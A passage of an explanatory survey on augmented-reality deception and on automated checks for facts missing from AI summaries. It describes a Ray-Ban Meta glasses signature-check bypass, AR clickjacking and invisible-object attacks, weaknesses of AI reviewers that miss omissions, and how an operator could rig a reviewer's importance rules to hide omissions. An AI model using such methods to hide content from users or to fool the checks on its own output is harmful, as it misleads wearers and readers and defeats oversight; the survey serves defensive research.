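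A device's lenses also affect how easily it can hide the sign. Glasses with see-through lenses, such as Microsoft's HoloLens, let in light from the room and add light from a small display. They can cover the sign with a bright virtual object, but most can't make a yellow sign look like part of a grey door, because the display can only add light. Headsets such as Meta's Quest 3 block the direct view and show video from their cameras. Every pixel goes through the compositor, so software can replace the sign with a convincing patch of door.

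Video headsets are easier to check than see-through lenses because they hold the final picture in memory, where other software can compare it with the camera image. With see-through lenses, real and virtual light combine only on the way into the eye, so software has to estimate the result using a camera in a slightly different position from the eye.

### Secure start-up and the lock on Meta's glasses

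Secure start-up is meant to ensure that a device runs only software its maker has approved. A small program built into the chip checks the signature on the next program before starting it. That program checks the operating system, which checks the apps. If a check fails, the process stops. Attestation, by contrast, only reports what the device loaded, and whoever reads the report decides what to do. Meta offers up to $30,000 for a lasting way around the whole start-up chain on its Quest headsets, compared with up to $130,000 for a way to take over accounts.

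These checks don't protect the wearer from the maker, which could sign an update that hides warning signs. They can also fail if an attacker can change the settings that control them. In *Hacking the meta ray-ban smartglasses*, pamoutaf (2026) describes running her own software on a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses.

The glasses have a camera and microphones but no display, and the owner controls them through a phone app. To support apps by outside developers, the phone installs an extra piece of Meta's software on the glasses. Up to and including firmware version 126, the glasses didn't check that this software came from Meta. The researcher altered the phone app while it was running to make it send her own program instead. Since the glasses had no screen, she had the program beep to report its progress. Four beeps meant it was ready to receive commands from the phone over Wi-Fi.

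The researcher lost her access to the Meta smart glasses after about five days. Version 127 had introduced a signature check, but a settings file that reached the glasses through the phone could turn it off. According to Arntz (2026), in *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code*, the glasses checked only the file's format, not whether anyone had tampered with it, so changing a single byte disabled the signature check.

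The attack requires control of the paired phone, so it doesn't let someone take over a stranger's glasses remotely. The program had only the rights of an ordinary app, and the researcher didn't show that it could use the camera or read stored recordings. But it could play sounds to the wearer, so a hostile program could presumably have played false spoken messages, although changing the assistant's answers might have required deeper access.

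According to Antipov (2026), in *Android с сюрпризом за 500 евро*, Meta paid a bounty for the report after a dispute over the amount and agreed to publication. It is less clear whether Meta has fixed everything. List (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s Smart Glasses*, writes that the steps won't work on newer firmware, but Antipov notes that the researcher only assumed this and that her account includes no independent confirmation. Meta could address the problem by also signing the settings file and having the glasses check that signature.

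### Apps that share the same view

Operating systems isolate apps from each other, so a game can't read or change a navigation app's memory. But virtual objects from different sources can still occupy the same space in front of the wearer. The system has to decide which one the wearer sees and which one responds when the wearer selects something.

*Toward Safer Augmented Reality* (Cheng, 2025), a University of Washington dissertation, reports tests of five attacks that researchers built, in which one component of an app works against another. For example, a developer might unknowingly include a malicious advertising library in an app. The tests covered Google's ARCore, Apple's ARKit, Microsoft's HoloLens, Meta's Oculus and WebXR, which runs in a browser.

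In the clickjacking attack, the attacker puts a bait object in the same place as an advertisement, so that the advertisement receives the click when the user selects the bait. Another attack surrounds an object, or the user, with an invisible cage that blocks all selections. A third generates a fake click on an advertisement outside the user's view. In the fourth, an invisible object over a PIN pad intercepts the user's input and then triggers the real pad, so nothing seems wrong. The last attack uses a transparent object to erase a competitor's advertisement. Graphics software often doesn't draw anything behind a nearer surface, which would explain how an invisible surface can hide a visible object.

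All five platforms allowed at least three of these attacks, though some behaved inconsistently from one trial to the next. The attacker and the victim were parts of the same app, so the tests don't show that one separately installed app could do this to another. The erasure attack removed a virtual object, which is easier than removing a real sign. Several of the attacks rely on objects that the user can't see, so a platform could block them by refusing to send input to those objects.

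### Rules for what virtual objects may cover

An operating system can also restrict where apps draw. The best-known design is Arya, which Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Securing Augmented Reality Output*. Without such a system, each app's developer has to keep its virtual objects from covering anything important, which offers little protection if the developer is careless or malicious. Arya moves this job to a central part of the platform that every virtual object has to pass through.

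A rule in such a system has a condition and a consequence. For example, a rule might make a virtual object transparent if it covers a safety sign. To apply this rule, the platform needs recognition software that finds signs in the camera image, and it must know where each app will draw. It then fades any virtual object that overlaps a sign. Rules that can only fade or remove virtual objects are easy to combine because they can't move the same object in different directions.

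Tech Policy Lab's *Securing Augmented Reality Output*, a summary of the research, gives the example of a virtual object that hides a pedestrian from a driver. Similar rules could stop a filter that removes clutter, such as FocusAdapt, from erasing a warning sign. To erase the sign in a video headset, an app would have to draw a patch of false background over it. A rule that protects safety signs would make the patch transparent, so the sign would reappear.

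Arya controls when and where apps display things but not what those things mean. An app could therefore put a label reading "Power off" next to the high-voltage sign without breaking a rule against covering the sign. The rules also protect only the kinds of objects that someone has listed and the software can recognise, so a handwritten note on the door might not be protected. And Arya relies on a trustworthy operating system, so it can't restrain the company that controls the platform.

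### Marks that only the system can draw

The compositor can track which pixels came from the camera and which came from an app. It could therefore outline all virtual content in a layer that no app can draw on, much as a browser keeps its address bar outside the control of web pages. In a video headset, this would also reveal when an app had erased a sign from a door, because the outline would surround the patch drawn over the sign.

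An app might draw a fake outline around a real sign to make it look virtual. The system could prevent this by drawing its own outlines in a secret colour or pattern that the wearer has chosen, but only if apps can't capture the finished picture and copy it. Outlining every virtual object would also clutter the view. A button that briefly removes all virtual content might be more useful. See-through glasses could do this by cutting power to the display, which requires little trust in the software. In a video headset, the wearer would have to trust the compositor to show the real camera image, or take the headset off.

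### Detecting covered objects and changed meanings

A detector can use a vision-language model to identify the important objects in a scene instead of relying on a fixed list. Xiu (2025), in *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience*, summarises a system called ViDDAR that checks whether virtual objects hide important real ones. The model first names the key objects in the camera image, such as a stop sign. Other software then finds each object and marks its pixels, and ViDDAR compares them with the pixels that virtual content occupies.

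ViDDAR raises an alarm when virtual content hides more than a set share of a real object, such as a warning sign. If the sign takes up 4,000 pixels and a virtual arrow covers 1,200 of them, the arrow hides 30% of the sign. When the hidden share exceeds the threshold, the Quest 3 version makes the arrow translucent. ViDDAR was 92.15% accurate on 306 pairs of images, with an average delay of 533 milliseconds, in which a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 75 centimetres.

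ViDDAR isn't designed to detect an overlay that changes only a small detail. A few virtual strokes can turn "Exit 3" into "Exit 8", and an overlay can change a food label's warning from "traces of nuts" to "traces of milk". *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) introduces VIM-Sense for such cases. VIM-Sense extracts the text from the camera image and from the augmented image, then gives both images and both texts to a vision-language model. The model describes the real scene and what the virtual content adds, assesses whether the addition changes the scene's meaning, and answers yes or no.

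Xiu and Gorlatova tested VIM-Sense on 452 pairs of short videos, of which 241 contained an attack. Using GPT-4o, it classified 88.94% of the pairs correctly. It missed 26 attacks and raised 24 false alarms on the 211 harmless pairs. The average delay was 7.07 seconds, during which a person walking covers about ten metres. Most of this delay came from the model's step-by-step analysis. A shorter prompt that skipped those steps cut the delay to 3.35 seconds but lowered accuracy to 62.83%.

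False alarms would be a serious problem in everyday use. If one scene in 1,000 contained an attack, a detector with these error rates would raise about 127 false alarms for every real attack it caught. The false alarm rate might be lower in practice, since many of the harmless test videos deliberately resembled attacks. Making the detector more cautious led to many more false alarms. When Xiu and Gorlatova instructed the model to assume that users are easy to fool, it missed only 13 attacks but raised 125 false alarms.

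A simple program detected text hidden by virtual content slightly more accurately than VIM-Sense did, at 89.66% compared with 86.21%. The program raised an alarm if less than 90% of the text in the camera image was still present in the augmented image. It took about a second and used no language model. The difference was only two of 58 video pairs, but the result suggests that a simple program may be enough to find missing text if it has the original image.

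### Judging only the finished picture

An ordinary app may not have the original image. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can detect deception from the finished picture alone. Its benchmark, ContrAR, has 312 videos recorded with a Quest 3. In half of them, two pieces of virtual content contradict each other, such as text that says the restroom is on the right and an arrow that points left.

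The researchers gave 11 models either the middle frame of each video or three frames from different points. The table shows the better result for seven of the models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Frames | Accuracy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 88.1% | 19.3 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 86.5% | 16.6 s |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 84.6% | 7.3 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 84.0% | 14.3 s |
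| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 68.6% | 18.0 s |
| Grok-4 | 1 | 68.3% | 27.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 59.0% | 4.3 s |

GPT-4o's accuracy was within four percentage points of GPT-5's, and it took less than 40% as long. But it still took seven seconds, which is too long for someone about to open a door. Slower models weren't always more accurate. Extra frames didn't always help either, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 79.8% with one frame to 71.5% with three. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

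ContrAR counts a scene as an attack only if at least two virtual elements conflict, and better models won't remove this more basic limit. An app that erases the warning sign and adds nothing else creates no such conflict. A false label doesn't count as an attack either, unless another virtual element contradicts it.

The ContrAR benchmark also assumes that the operating system, the compositor and the cloud service that runs the detector are all trustworthy. This makes sense for studying malicious apps. But a headset maker may control all three, so a good score on ContrAR doesn't show whether customers could detect the company secretly steering them.

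### What it takes to notice a removal

A picture of a plain door looks the same whether the door never had a sign or had one that software removed. To tell the difference, a detector needs other evidence of what was there, ideally a trusted copy of the unedited camera image.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality*, propose a score for how far a view has departed from such a reference. A vision-language model describes the objects in the reference scene, and the system stores them as a graph, with a weight for each object's importance. It later makes a similar graph of what the user sees and matches the objects. Because a model may describe one sign in different words each time, another program converts each description into a list of numbers, E, that represents its meaning. The distance between two descriptions is:

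d = √(1 − Sim(E₁, E₂))

Sim is the similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A missing object has a distance of 1 by definition, so the same score covers objects that someone has removed, added or changed.

In an untouched scene, variation in the wording produces an average distance of 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The system raises an alarm when a distance is more than two standard deviations above this average, or about 0.54. In a demonstration based on an agricultural drone, deleting the map gave a distance of 1, which is 6.2 standard deviations above the average. A changed route was 3.6 standard deviations above it, and a fake control panel was 2.9.

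Three examples are too few to establish how often the system would miss an attack. False alarms could also be frequent. If ordinary distances follow a bell curve, about 2.3% exceed the threshold, so a system that made one comparison per second would raise about 80 false alarms an hour. The model might also omit the sign from one of its descriptions, which would look like a removal.

The method needs a stored reference, which limits where it can work. A factory could prepare one for each of its control rooms, but nobody has one for every street a person might walk down. On a street without a stored reference, the detector would have to build one from the live camera image.

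The detector needs a camera image from a source that the suspected software can't alter. If that software is an app, the operating system can give the detector its own copy. If it is the operating system, the camera would have to sign each frame before any other software handles it. The detector also needs proof of what the display showed, because a compromised compositor could send it an unaltered picture and show the wearer a different one. Attestation could identify which compositor the headset loaded, but not whether that compositor sends the detector the same picture it displays.

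Outsiders could test the headset from the wearer's position without relying on any of these parts. A consumer group could mount a small camera where the eye would be, point the headset at warning signs, and compare the pictures with those from an ordinary camera beside the headset. Like the tests with volunteers' mailboxes, this could miss a headset that hides signs only from a particular person or only at a particular place.

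## Automated checks for facts missing from a summary

Even if the assistant shows the recall notice, its summary may leave out the sentence telling owners to stop using the cooker. Completeness proofs for lists can't detect this, because the message itself isn't missing. A second AI model could catch such omissions by comparing each summary with its source. AI models already check medical notes this way, but they find added facts much more easily than missing ones.

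A reviewer can check a summary's claim that the lid has injured 12 people by looking for that number in the notice. If the summary doesn't tell owners to stop using the cooker, every sentence in it may still be true, so the reviewer has to work out what the summary should have contained, which is much of the work of writing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on answer keys, which list the acceptable answers to a question. Models that reviewed these lists noticed wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones.

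### Finding missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) was the first clear measurement of this weakness. It tested whether 14 models could identify the missing lines when given an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to software on GitHub. The F1 score combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged only 71.2%.

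To test whether the format caused the errors, the researchers added lines from Harry Potter to the poems and code instead of removing lines. Three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their performance was an average of 56.9% lower when lines were missing.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a text a language model draws on. The model computes a "key" for every token it reads and compares these keys with a "query" representing the information it needs. A missing line has no tokens and therefore no keys. When the researchers put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This supports their explanation but doesn't help a reviewer find omissions, because the reviewer would need to know where the gaps were to place the placeholders.

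Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is bad news for a user whose summary lacks one warning.

These models are old, and newer ones have nearly solved the easier parts of the test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code it scored 23.4% or 44.7%, depending on how the researchers built the test software. Scores for the latest models are hard to find, and the leaderboard in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists Gemini 2.5 Flash first.

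Recent models still have trouble noticing when part of an image is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on 452 images with an essential part removed. On average, the models recognised that the part wasn't visible 50.6% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol was right about 99.8% of the original images but only 46.9% of the edited ones. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right about 70.1% of the edited images.

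### Reviewing notes by AI scribes

An ordinary program that compares two files line by line would get a perfect score on AbsenceBench, but it would be useless on a summary because a summary rewords its source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied the harder task of checking summaries for missing facts, using AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In a companion study, *One note in three* (2026), they put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. In earlier human audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

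The researchers tested reviewers on 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a corrected note and a copy with exactly one known flaw. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact, and in 202 it had something added or altered. To make each pair, they listed the facts in the transcript, corrected the doctor's note to match, and then made the flawed copy. They corrected the doctors' notes first because all 98 that they checked differed materially from the transcript, with averages of 7 and 11 differences per note in the two collections.

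Fox and colleagues then built eight reviewers from one model by combining three choices:

- **What to check:** only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether anything important is missing.
- **How to answer:** yes or no, or a score from 0 to 10.
- **How often to ask:** once, or eight times with the answers combined.

The first measure, paired discrimination, is how often a reviewer rated the flawed copy below the clean note, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight reviewers scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

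In real use there is no clean note to compare against, so the researchers also measured how often each reviewer flagged a single note. Among the reviewers that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The yes-or-no reviewers that looked for gaps flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean ones.

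These reviewers had to answer without reasoning first. Letting one of them reason at length raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of notes. The choice of model also matters. With one of the same prompts, a Gemini model caught about 20% of notes with an omission and flagged less than 4% of clean ones. But reasoning widened the gap between detecting additions and detecting omissions, and the Gemini model was also much better at finding additions than omissions.

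### Listing the facts and checking each one

Replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with many narrow ones helped more. In the list-and-check method, a model first reads only the source and lists its facts, and each fact is graded for importance. A model then looks for each fact in the summary, a kind of look-up that models do well.

Suppose the recall notice reads:

> Stop using your K6 pressure cooker now. The lid can blow off, even when the lock light is green. The fault affects cookers made before March 2025. Send us the serial number by January 31 and we will replace your cooker free of charge.

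The assistant summarises it like this:

> The maker is recalling K6 pressure cookers made before March 2025 because the lid can blow off. Owners can get a free replacement.

The list might look like this:

| Fact in the notice | Importance | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners should stop using the cooker now | Critical | No |
| The lid can blow off | Critical | Yes |
| This can happen even when the lock light is green | Supporting | No |
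| The fault affects K6 cookers made before March 2025 | Critical | Yes |
| Owners can get a free replacement | Supporting | Yes |
| They must send the serial number by January 31 | Supporting | No |

A reviewer that only looks for unsupported claims would pass this summary, because everything in it is true. The list shows three missing facts. Flagging every missing fact would mean rejecting almost any summary, since summaries are supposed to leave things out, so Fox and colleagues flag a note only if it lacks a critical fact. Here, the reviewer would report that the summary doesn't tell owners to stop using the cooker.

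Measuring the share of facts that a note covers works much less well than the rule about critical facts. With about 38 facts per consultation, one missing fact barely changes the share. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. In a smaller test, at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of notes with an omission, while a cut-off on the share caught 7.6%.

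In the main test, the rule caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. A second version put the whole procedure into a single prompt, written by optimisation software, and let the model reason at length. It caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both did better on critical omissions, where the rule caught 39.7% and the second version caught 58.9%.

The single prompt cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps, but it returns only a score. The separate steps identify the missing fact, which a reader can then check in seconds.

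The separate steps and the single prompt would both miss most omissions. If 100 of 1,000 summaries were missing facts, the separate steps would find about 25 of them and raise 24 false alarms, while the single prompt would find about 37 and raise 56 false alarms.

The benchmark may favour the method, because Fox and colleagues built the benchmark by listing facts too. They also sell evaluation software. However, a simpler list-based reviewer with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well. A doctor who didn't know which reviewer was which also sided with the list-and-check method in all ten disagreements the researchers selected, but the doctor was a co-author.

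On 261 real notes from the commercial scribes, the separate steps caught 51.7% of notes with a verified omission but flagged 22.4% of the others. The single prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the companion study missed. After the researchers adjusted its cut-off, the single prompt caught 32.2% and flagged 5.2%. An operator would therefore have to set the cut-off again for each new kind of summary.

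The list-and-check method also can't detect invented facts, because it only checks whether the source's facts appear in the summary. If the summary claimed that the lid had injured 12 people, the table above would be the same. An ordinary reviewer still needs to look for additions.

### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both versions usually fail when a fact is missing from the place where it belongs but appears elsewhere in the note. The main test had 57 such cases. The separate steps caught none, and the single prompt caught four.

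Suppose the assistant writes a longer summary of the recall notice. Its "What to do" section mentions only the serial number, and the maker's instruction to stop using the cooker is in the "Background" section. The reviewer passes the summary because the fact is there, but a user who reads only "What to do" will keep using the cooker. In 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind that the researchers built, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the mention they removed. Checking each section separately might help, but Fox and colleagues haven't tested it.

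### Changing the source and watching the summary

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test whether a summary depends on a particular fact. They change that fact in the source and measure how much less likely the same summary becomes. This is possible because a language model can assign a probability to each token of an existing text. For a source X and a summary S of T tokens, the average log-probability is:

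ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

If X′ is the altered source, the effect of the change is:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Suppose X′ says that the fault affects cookers made before June 2023. The assistant's short summary gives the date as March 2025, which conflicts with X′, so its average might fall from −1.20 to −1.50, a Δ of 0.30. A summary that doesn't mention the date might go from −1.30 to −1.31, a Δ of 0.01. A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact. Averaging over several replacements makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

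The researchers tried this with four open models on 80 pairs of summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without it. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen summary with an omission scores as more suspicious than one without. It ranged from 0.764 to 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only reads the text. When they matched the changes to the wrong facts, the result was close to guessing.

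However, the models also reacted when a fact in the source was reworded without changing its meaning. Subtracting this effect lowered the scores for single replacements from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from shared wording, so a summary that paraphrases a fact could look as if it had left the fact out. Karkehabadi and colleagues also leave open which facts to test, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

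### Learning what matters from past summaries

Judgements of importance vary a lot. Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same medical details without written rules. The models' agreement was 0.177, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.662 with written rules, although that test used a different pair of models and more details.

Models and doctors can also flag the same answer as incomplete for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews by models and doctors of chatbots' medical answers. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the doctor looked for advice to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model listed conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

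*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses doctors' past summaries to predict which facts in a medical record are important. The researchers collected the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a doctor's summary. A language model labelled which of the 2.9 million sentences in the records the summaries covered in some form, and the researchers trained a much smaller model to predict these labels for new records. When an AI system summarises a new admission, OmitEHR picks the 100 sentences in the record that a doctor would most likely have covered, and a language model checks whether each is in the summary.

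Two doctors reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 AI summaries. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary with OmitEHR, compared with 3.32 when a language model judged importance directly. Both doctors confirmed an average of only 2.84 with OmitEHR and 0.68 with the direct method, so the two doctors often disagreed. Screening a summary with OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. Nobody read the full records to count the omissions it missed, so the share it finds is unknown.

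A model trained this way copies past habits, including bad ones. If doctors routinely left out a certain kind of fact, OmitEHR would learn to treat it as unimportant. The method would also be hard to apply to email, because few people have thousands of trusted summaries of their own mail. An operator could train on clicks instead, but clicks show what attracts people's attention, which may not be what they need to know.

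*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets a hospital choose what share of omissions the check may miss. The software scores each source sentence for its importance and for how well the summary covers it, then sets a cut-off for each score using examples with known omissions. If the hospital chooses a limit of 15%, the procedure gives 95% confidence that the cut-offs will leave, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions unflagged.

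The limit held on average in tests with five kinds of documents. But for the three kinds with long sources, the software had to show readers 62% to 72% of the source sentences, which defeats much of the purpose of a summary. The guarantee also assumes that new documents resemble the examples, and the labels in those examples determine what counts as an omission. In these tests, another language model supplied the labels.

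### When the operator runs the reviewer

All these methods need the source. An operator who supplies it can withhold the recall notice from both the summariser and the reviewer, and the reviewer will find nothing missing. An independent reviewer would have to get the mail directly from the mail server, which raises the same privacy problem as an independent list of arrivals. At the prices Fox and colleagues measured for medical notes, checking 40 messages would cost $18 with the separate steps or about $1.80 with the single prompt. Most emails are shorter than a consultation, so the cost would probably be lower.

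The operator may also set the standard of importance, and one line in the reviewer's instructions can be enough to do it. Fox and colleagues' own company uses a reviewer whose instructions include the line "omissions are NOT errors". Such a line can have an innocent reason, since a good note is often short. Deleting the line didn't improve detection, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%.

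An operator who wanted to protect an advertiser could less visibly grade "stop using the cooker" as supporting instead of critical. The reviewer would then correctly report that the summary contained every critical fact, and attestation would confirm that the approved reviewer had run. Buying the reviewer from another company wouldn't help if the operator still wrote the grading rules.

Publishing those rules would let outsiders spot a bad one. The operator could also record a hash of the list of facts and their grades in a witnessed log before the assistant writes its summary, so that nobody could later change the list unnoticed to match the summary. Having someone other than the operator write the rules would be better still. A user could require every summary to include deadlines, for example. A product-safety regulator could attach a signed list of essential facts to each recall notice,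 and the reviewer would only have to check that the summary included them all. Most messages don't come from a regulator, however, and advertisers would list their whole sales pitch as essential.

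## What people notice when content is added, altered or removed

Automated reviewers miss most omissions, so it would help if users could notice them without software. Researchers usually test this by giving volunteers a headset or document to work with, secretly tampering with it, and later asking what they noticed. Most headset experiments add or change something, and few remove anything.

### Fake objects in a real room

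Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Real?*, studied mixed reality, in which a headset places virtual objects among real ones. They had 12 experts invent attacks that would make people misjudge what is physically in front of them, then sorted the 36 scenarios into two classes. R is the set of real objects in a scene, and M is the set of objects the wearer perceives.

- **Injection:** M contains everything in R plus at least one virtual object. This may be a copy of a real object or something new, such as a false "Closed" sign on a shop.
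- **Overlay:** M and R contain the same number of objects, and each one in M matches one in R, but virtual content changes how it looks. A bin may look like a flower pot, or a plain T-shirt may appear to have a famous logo.

Injection is a form of insertion, and overlay is a form of alteration. The taxonomy has no class for omission, which would leave M with fewer objects than R. The classes came from the scenarios, so presumably few or none of the experts proposed erasing an object.

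The researchers then built four attacks for the Apple Vision Pro and tried them on 26 people who thought they were evaluating helpful apps. None of the attacks needed access to the raw camera image.

| Attack | What the headset added | What the 26 participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised advertisement (injection) | Three copies of real toy blocks, which played an advertisement when touched | All 26 touched a copy, and 22 of them mistook at least one for a real block |
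| Disguised containers (overlay) | Flowers on a bin, pens in a cup, fruit in a file tray | 22 gave up on the task that needed the bin, 17 on the cup and 7 on the tray |
| False surfaces (overlay) | Logos, patterns and slogans on pairs of identical products | 22 or 23 were influenced in each of three choices |
| Phantom obstacles (injection) | A wet-floor sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes | 23 walked around at least one, but only 3 thought an obstacle was real |

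Wang and colleagues report success rates of 85% to 100%, but they counted changes in behaviour, which don't always mean that someone was fooled. Of the 23 people who took a detour, 20 knew that the obstacle was virtual. One reasonably worried that it might be hiding something real. Many shoppers also knew that the logos were virtual but let them influence their choice, although they weren't spending real money. The study had no attack-free round for comparison.

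The closest thing in this study to an omission was a real bin hidden by virtual flowers. Participants knew there should be a bin because their to-do list told them to throw paper into one. Eleven people could tell that the flowers were virtual, but they assumed the whole flower pot was fake and didn't look for a real object underneath.

Nobody initially blamed an attacker for these oddities. When the blocks triggered advertisements, seven people blamed a bug and seven thought it was part of the experiment. The cover story probably encouraged such innocent explanations. Apps that felt easy to use weren't necessarily safe either. Participants rated the apps with false surfaces and phantom obstacles as easier to use than the other two, at about 80 points out of 100 compared with 70.

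People identified virtual objects more reliably by touch than by sight, because a hand passes through a virtual block. Touch is much less useful for detecting an erased warning sign, because the wearer would need a reason to feel for a sign on what looks like a plain door.

### Tampering that looks like a glitch

In *Inception Attacks*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced the entire interface of a virtual-reality headset. When a participant left an app, hidden software took them to a copy of the headset's home screen. The participant then opened a fake web browser and typed their institutional ID, which the attackers could record.

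Only one of the 27 participants voiced suspicion before the researchers revealed the attack. That person used virtual reality every day, but so did two others who suspected nothing. After the reveal, 14 people remembered differences, such as a cursor of the wrong size, but all except the one who had been suspicious had put these down to ordinary glitches. The other 13 hadn't noticed any difference.

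Yang and colleagues also tested whether people would notice that someone else's headset was under attack. Twelve participants answered questions from an interviewer in a virtual world. For the last two questions, the attacker replaced the interviewer's live voice with recordings. Ten participants suspected nothing. The other two knew the interviewer well. One of them had asked for a question to be clarified and got no answer, because the attacker had no suitable recording. This participant noticed something missing because people strongly expect a reply in conversation.

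In *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (2023), Cheng, Tian and colleagues measured how quickly a false image can change what people do. They asked 21 people wearing headsets to click a mouse when a red box on a real monitor turned green. When the headset displayed a virtual green box while the real one was still red, 15 of them clicked. The researchers had deliberately misaligned the virtual box and made it partly transparent, so participants could still see the real one.

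In interviews, 14 of 20 participants said they had first suspected glitches, and some assumed the extra boxes were there to help them. The attacks also slowed participants on clicks that nobody had interfered with. Participants were unusually slow on 39% of those clicks in the round with attacks, compared with 6% in the previous round. People who have learned to distrust a display may therefore react more slowly even when it is correct.

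### Changes nobody sees

In *SwitchAR*, Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer (2025) switched a video headset from the live camera image to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the same place, manipulated what the wearer saw, and switched back. None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and only one noticed the manipulation. Participants still couldn't detect the switch when the researchers told them there had been a manipulation and repeated the test. Such a reconstruction could presumably leave out the warning sign on a door while the wearer still believed they were looking through the camera.

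SwitchAR exploits two limits of attention. **Change blindness** is the failure to notice a change in a scene when something interrupts the view, such as a blink or a turn of the head. **Inattentional blindness** is the failure to notice something in plain sight while concentrating on something else. In a 1999 experiment, many people who were counting basketball passes in a video didn't see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

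Vasser, Kängsepp and Aru (2015), in *Change Blindness in 3D Virtual Reality*, measured change blindness in twelve virtual living rooms. In each room, one object kept disappearing and reappearing, always while the participant was looking elsewhere. Participants knew this and had 60 seconds to find the object. They failed in 137 of 551 trials, or about 25%, and only 3 of 46 people found all twelve objects. They found 79% of the nearby objects and 71% of the more distant ones.

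When people did identify the object, it had already disappeared or reappeared an average of 4.7 times. Someone walking towards a door gets much less help, because they don't know that anything will change and software may erase the warning sign only once. If the software erases the sign before it comes into view, there is no change to notice.

Vasser and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Cole and Liversedge that people tend to notice an object's sudden appearance more than its disappearance. The living-room experiment can't confirm this, because every object in it both appeared and disappeared.

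Cheng and colleagues tested inattentional blindness by having participants count red playing cards that the headset displayed one at a time. After 15 seconds, the real monitor behind the cards displayed a message telling participants to raise a hand immediately. The researchers then made the message more noticeable, first by changing the background, then by enlarging the text, and finally by flashing the screen in different colours. Thirteen of the 21 participants reacted only after the cards had gone.

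The first five participants got no special advice, and two of them reacted while the cards were still appearing. The researchers told the other 16 to stay aware of their surroundings, but ten of them still didn't react in time. These groups are too small to rule out a benefit from the advice. A malicious app may be able to make the wearer miss a warning sign without erasing it, by keeping them busy with something else.

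None of these experiments erased a real object and checked whether an unsuspecting wearer noticed. *DeepDR* (2023) comes close, describing diminished-reality software that removes objects from video, but its user study used edited clips of computer-generated rooms. The 64 participants watched the clips next to the originals, in which the researchers had highlighted the object to be removed. They rated the results more realistic than those of competing software. The clips were convincing even to people who knew where to look, but the study doesn't show how many people would have spotted the removal on their own.

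### When nothing happens

*Just stop doing everything for now!* (Sajid, Bukhari and colleagues, 2025) compared an attack that made the wrong thing happen with one that made nothing happen. Twenty students worked in pairs from separate rooms, using Microsoft HoloLens 2 headsets to assemble a picture of a rocket from virtual shapes. The researchers had briefed them on common cyberattacks and asked after each round whether they thought an attack had occurred.

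In the first attack, dragging one shape moved a different shape. In the second, an invisible box blocked the beam that people use to select things from a distance. People could still see the shapes inside the box and move them by walking up and grabbing them. About 30% of participants reported no attack when the wrong shape moved, compared with more than 50% when the box blocked the beam.

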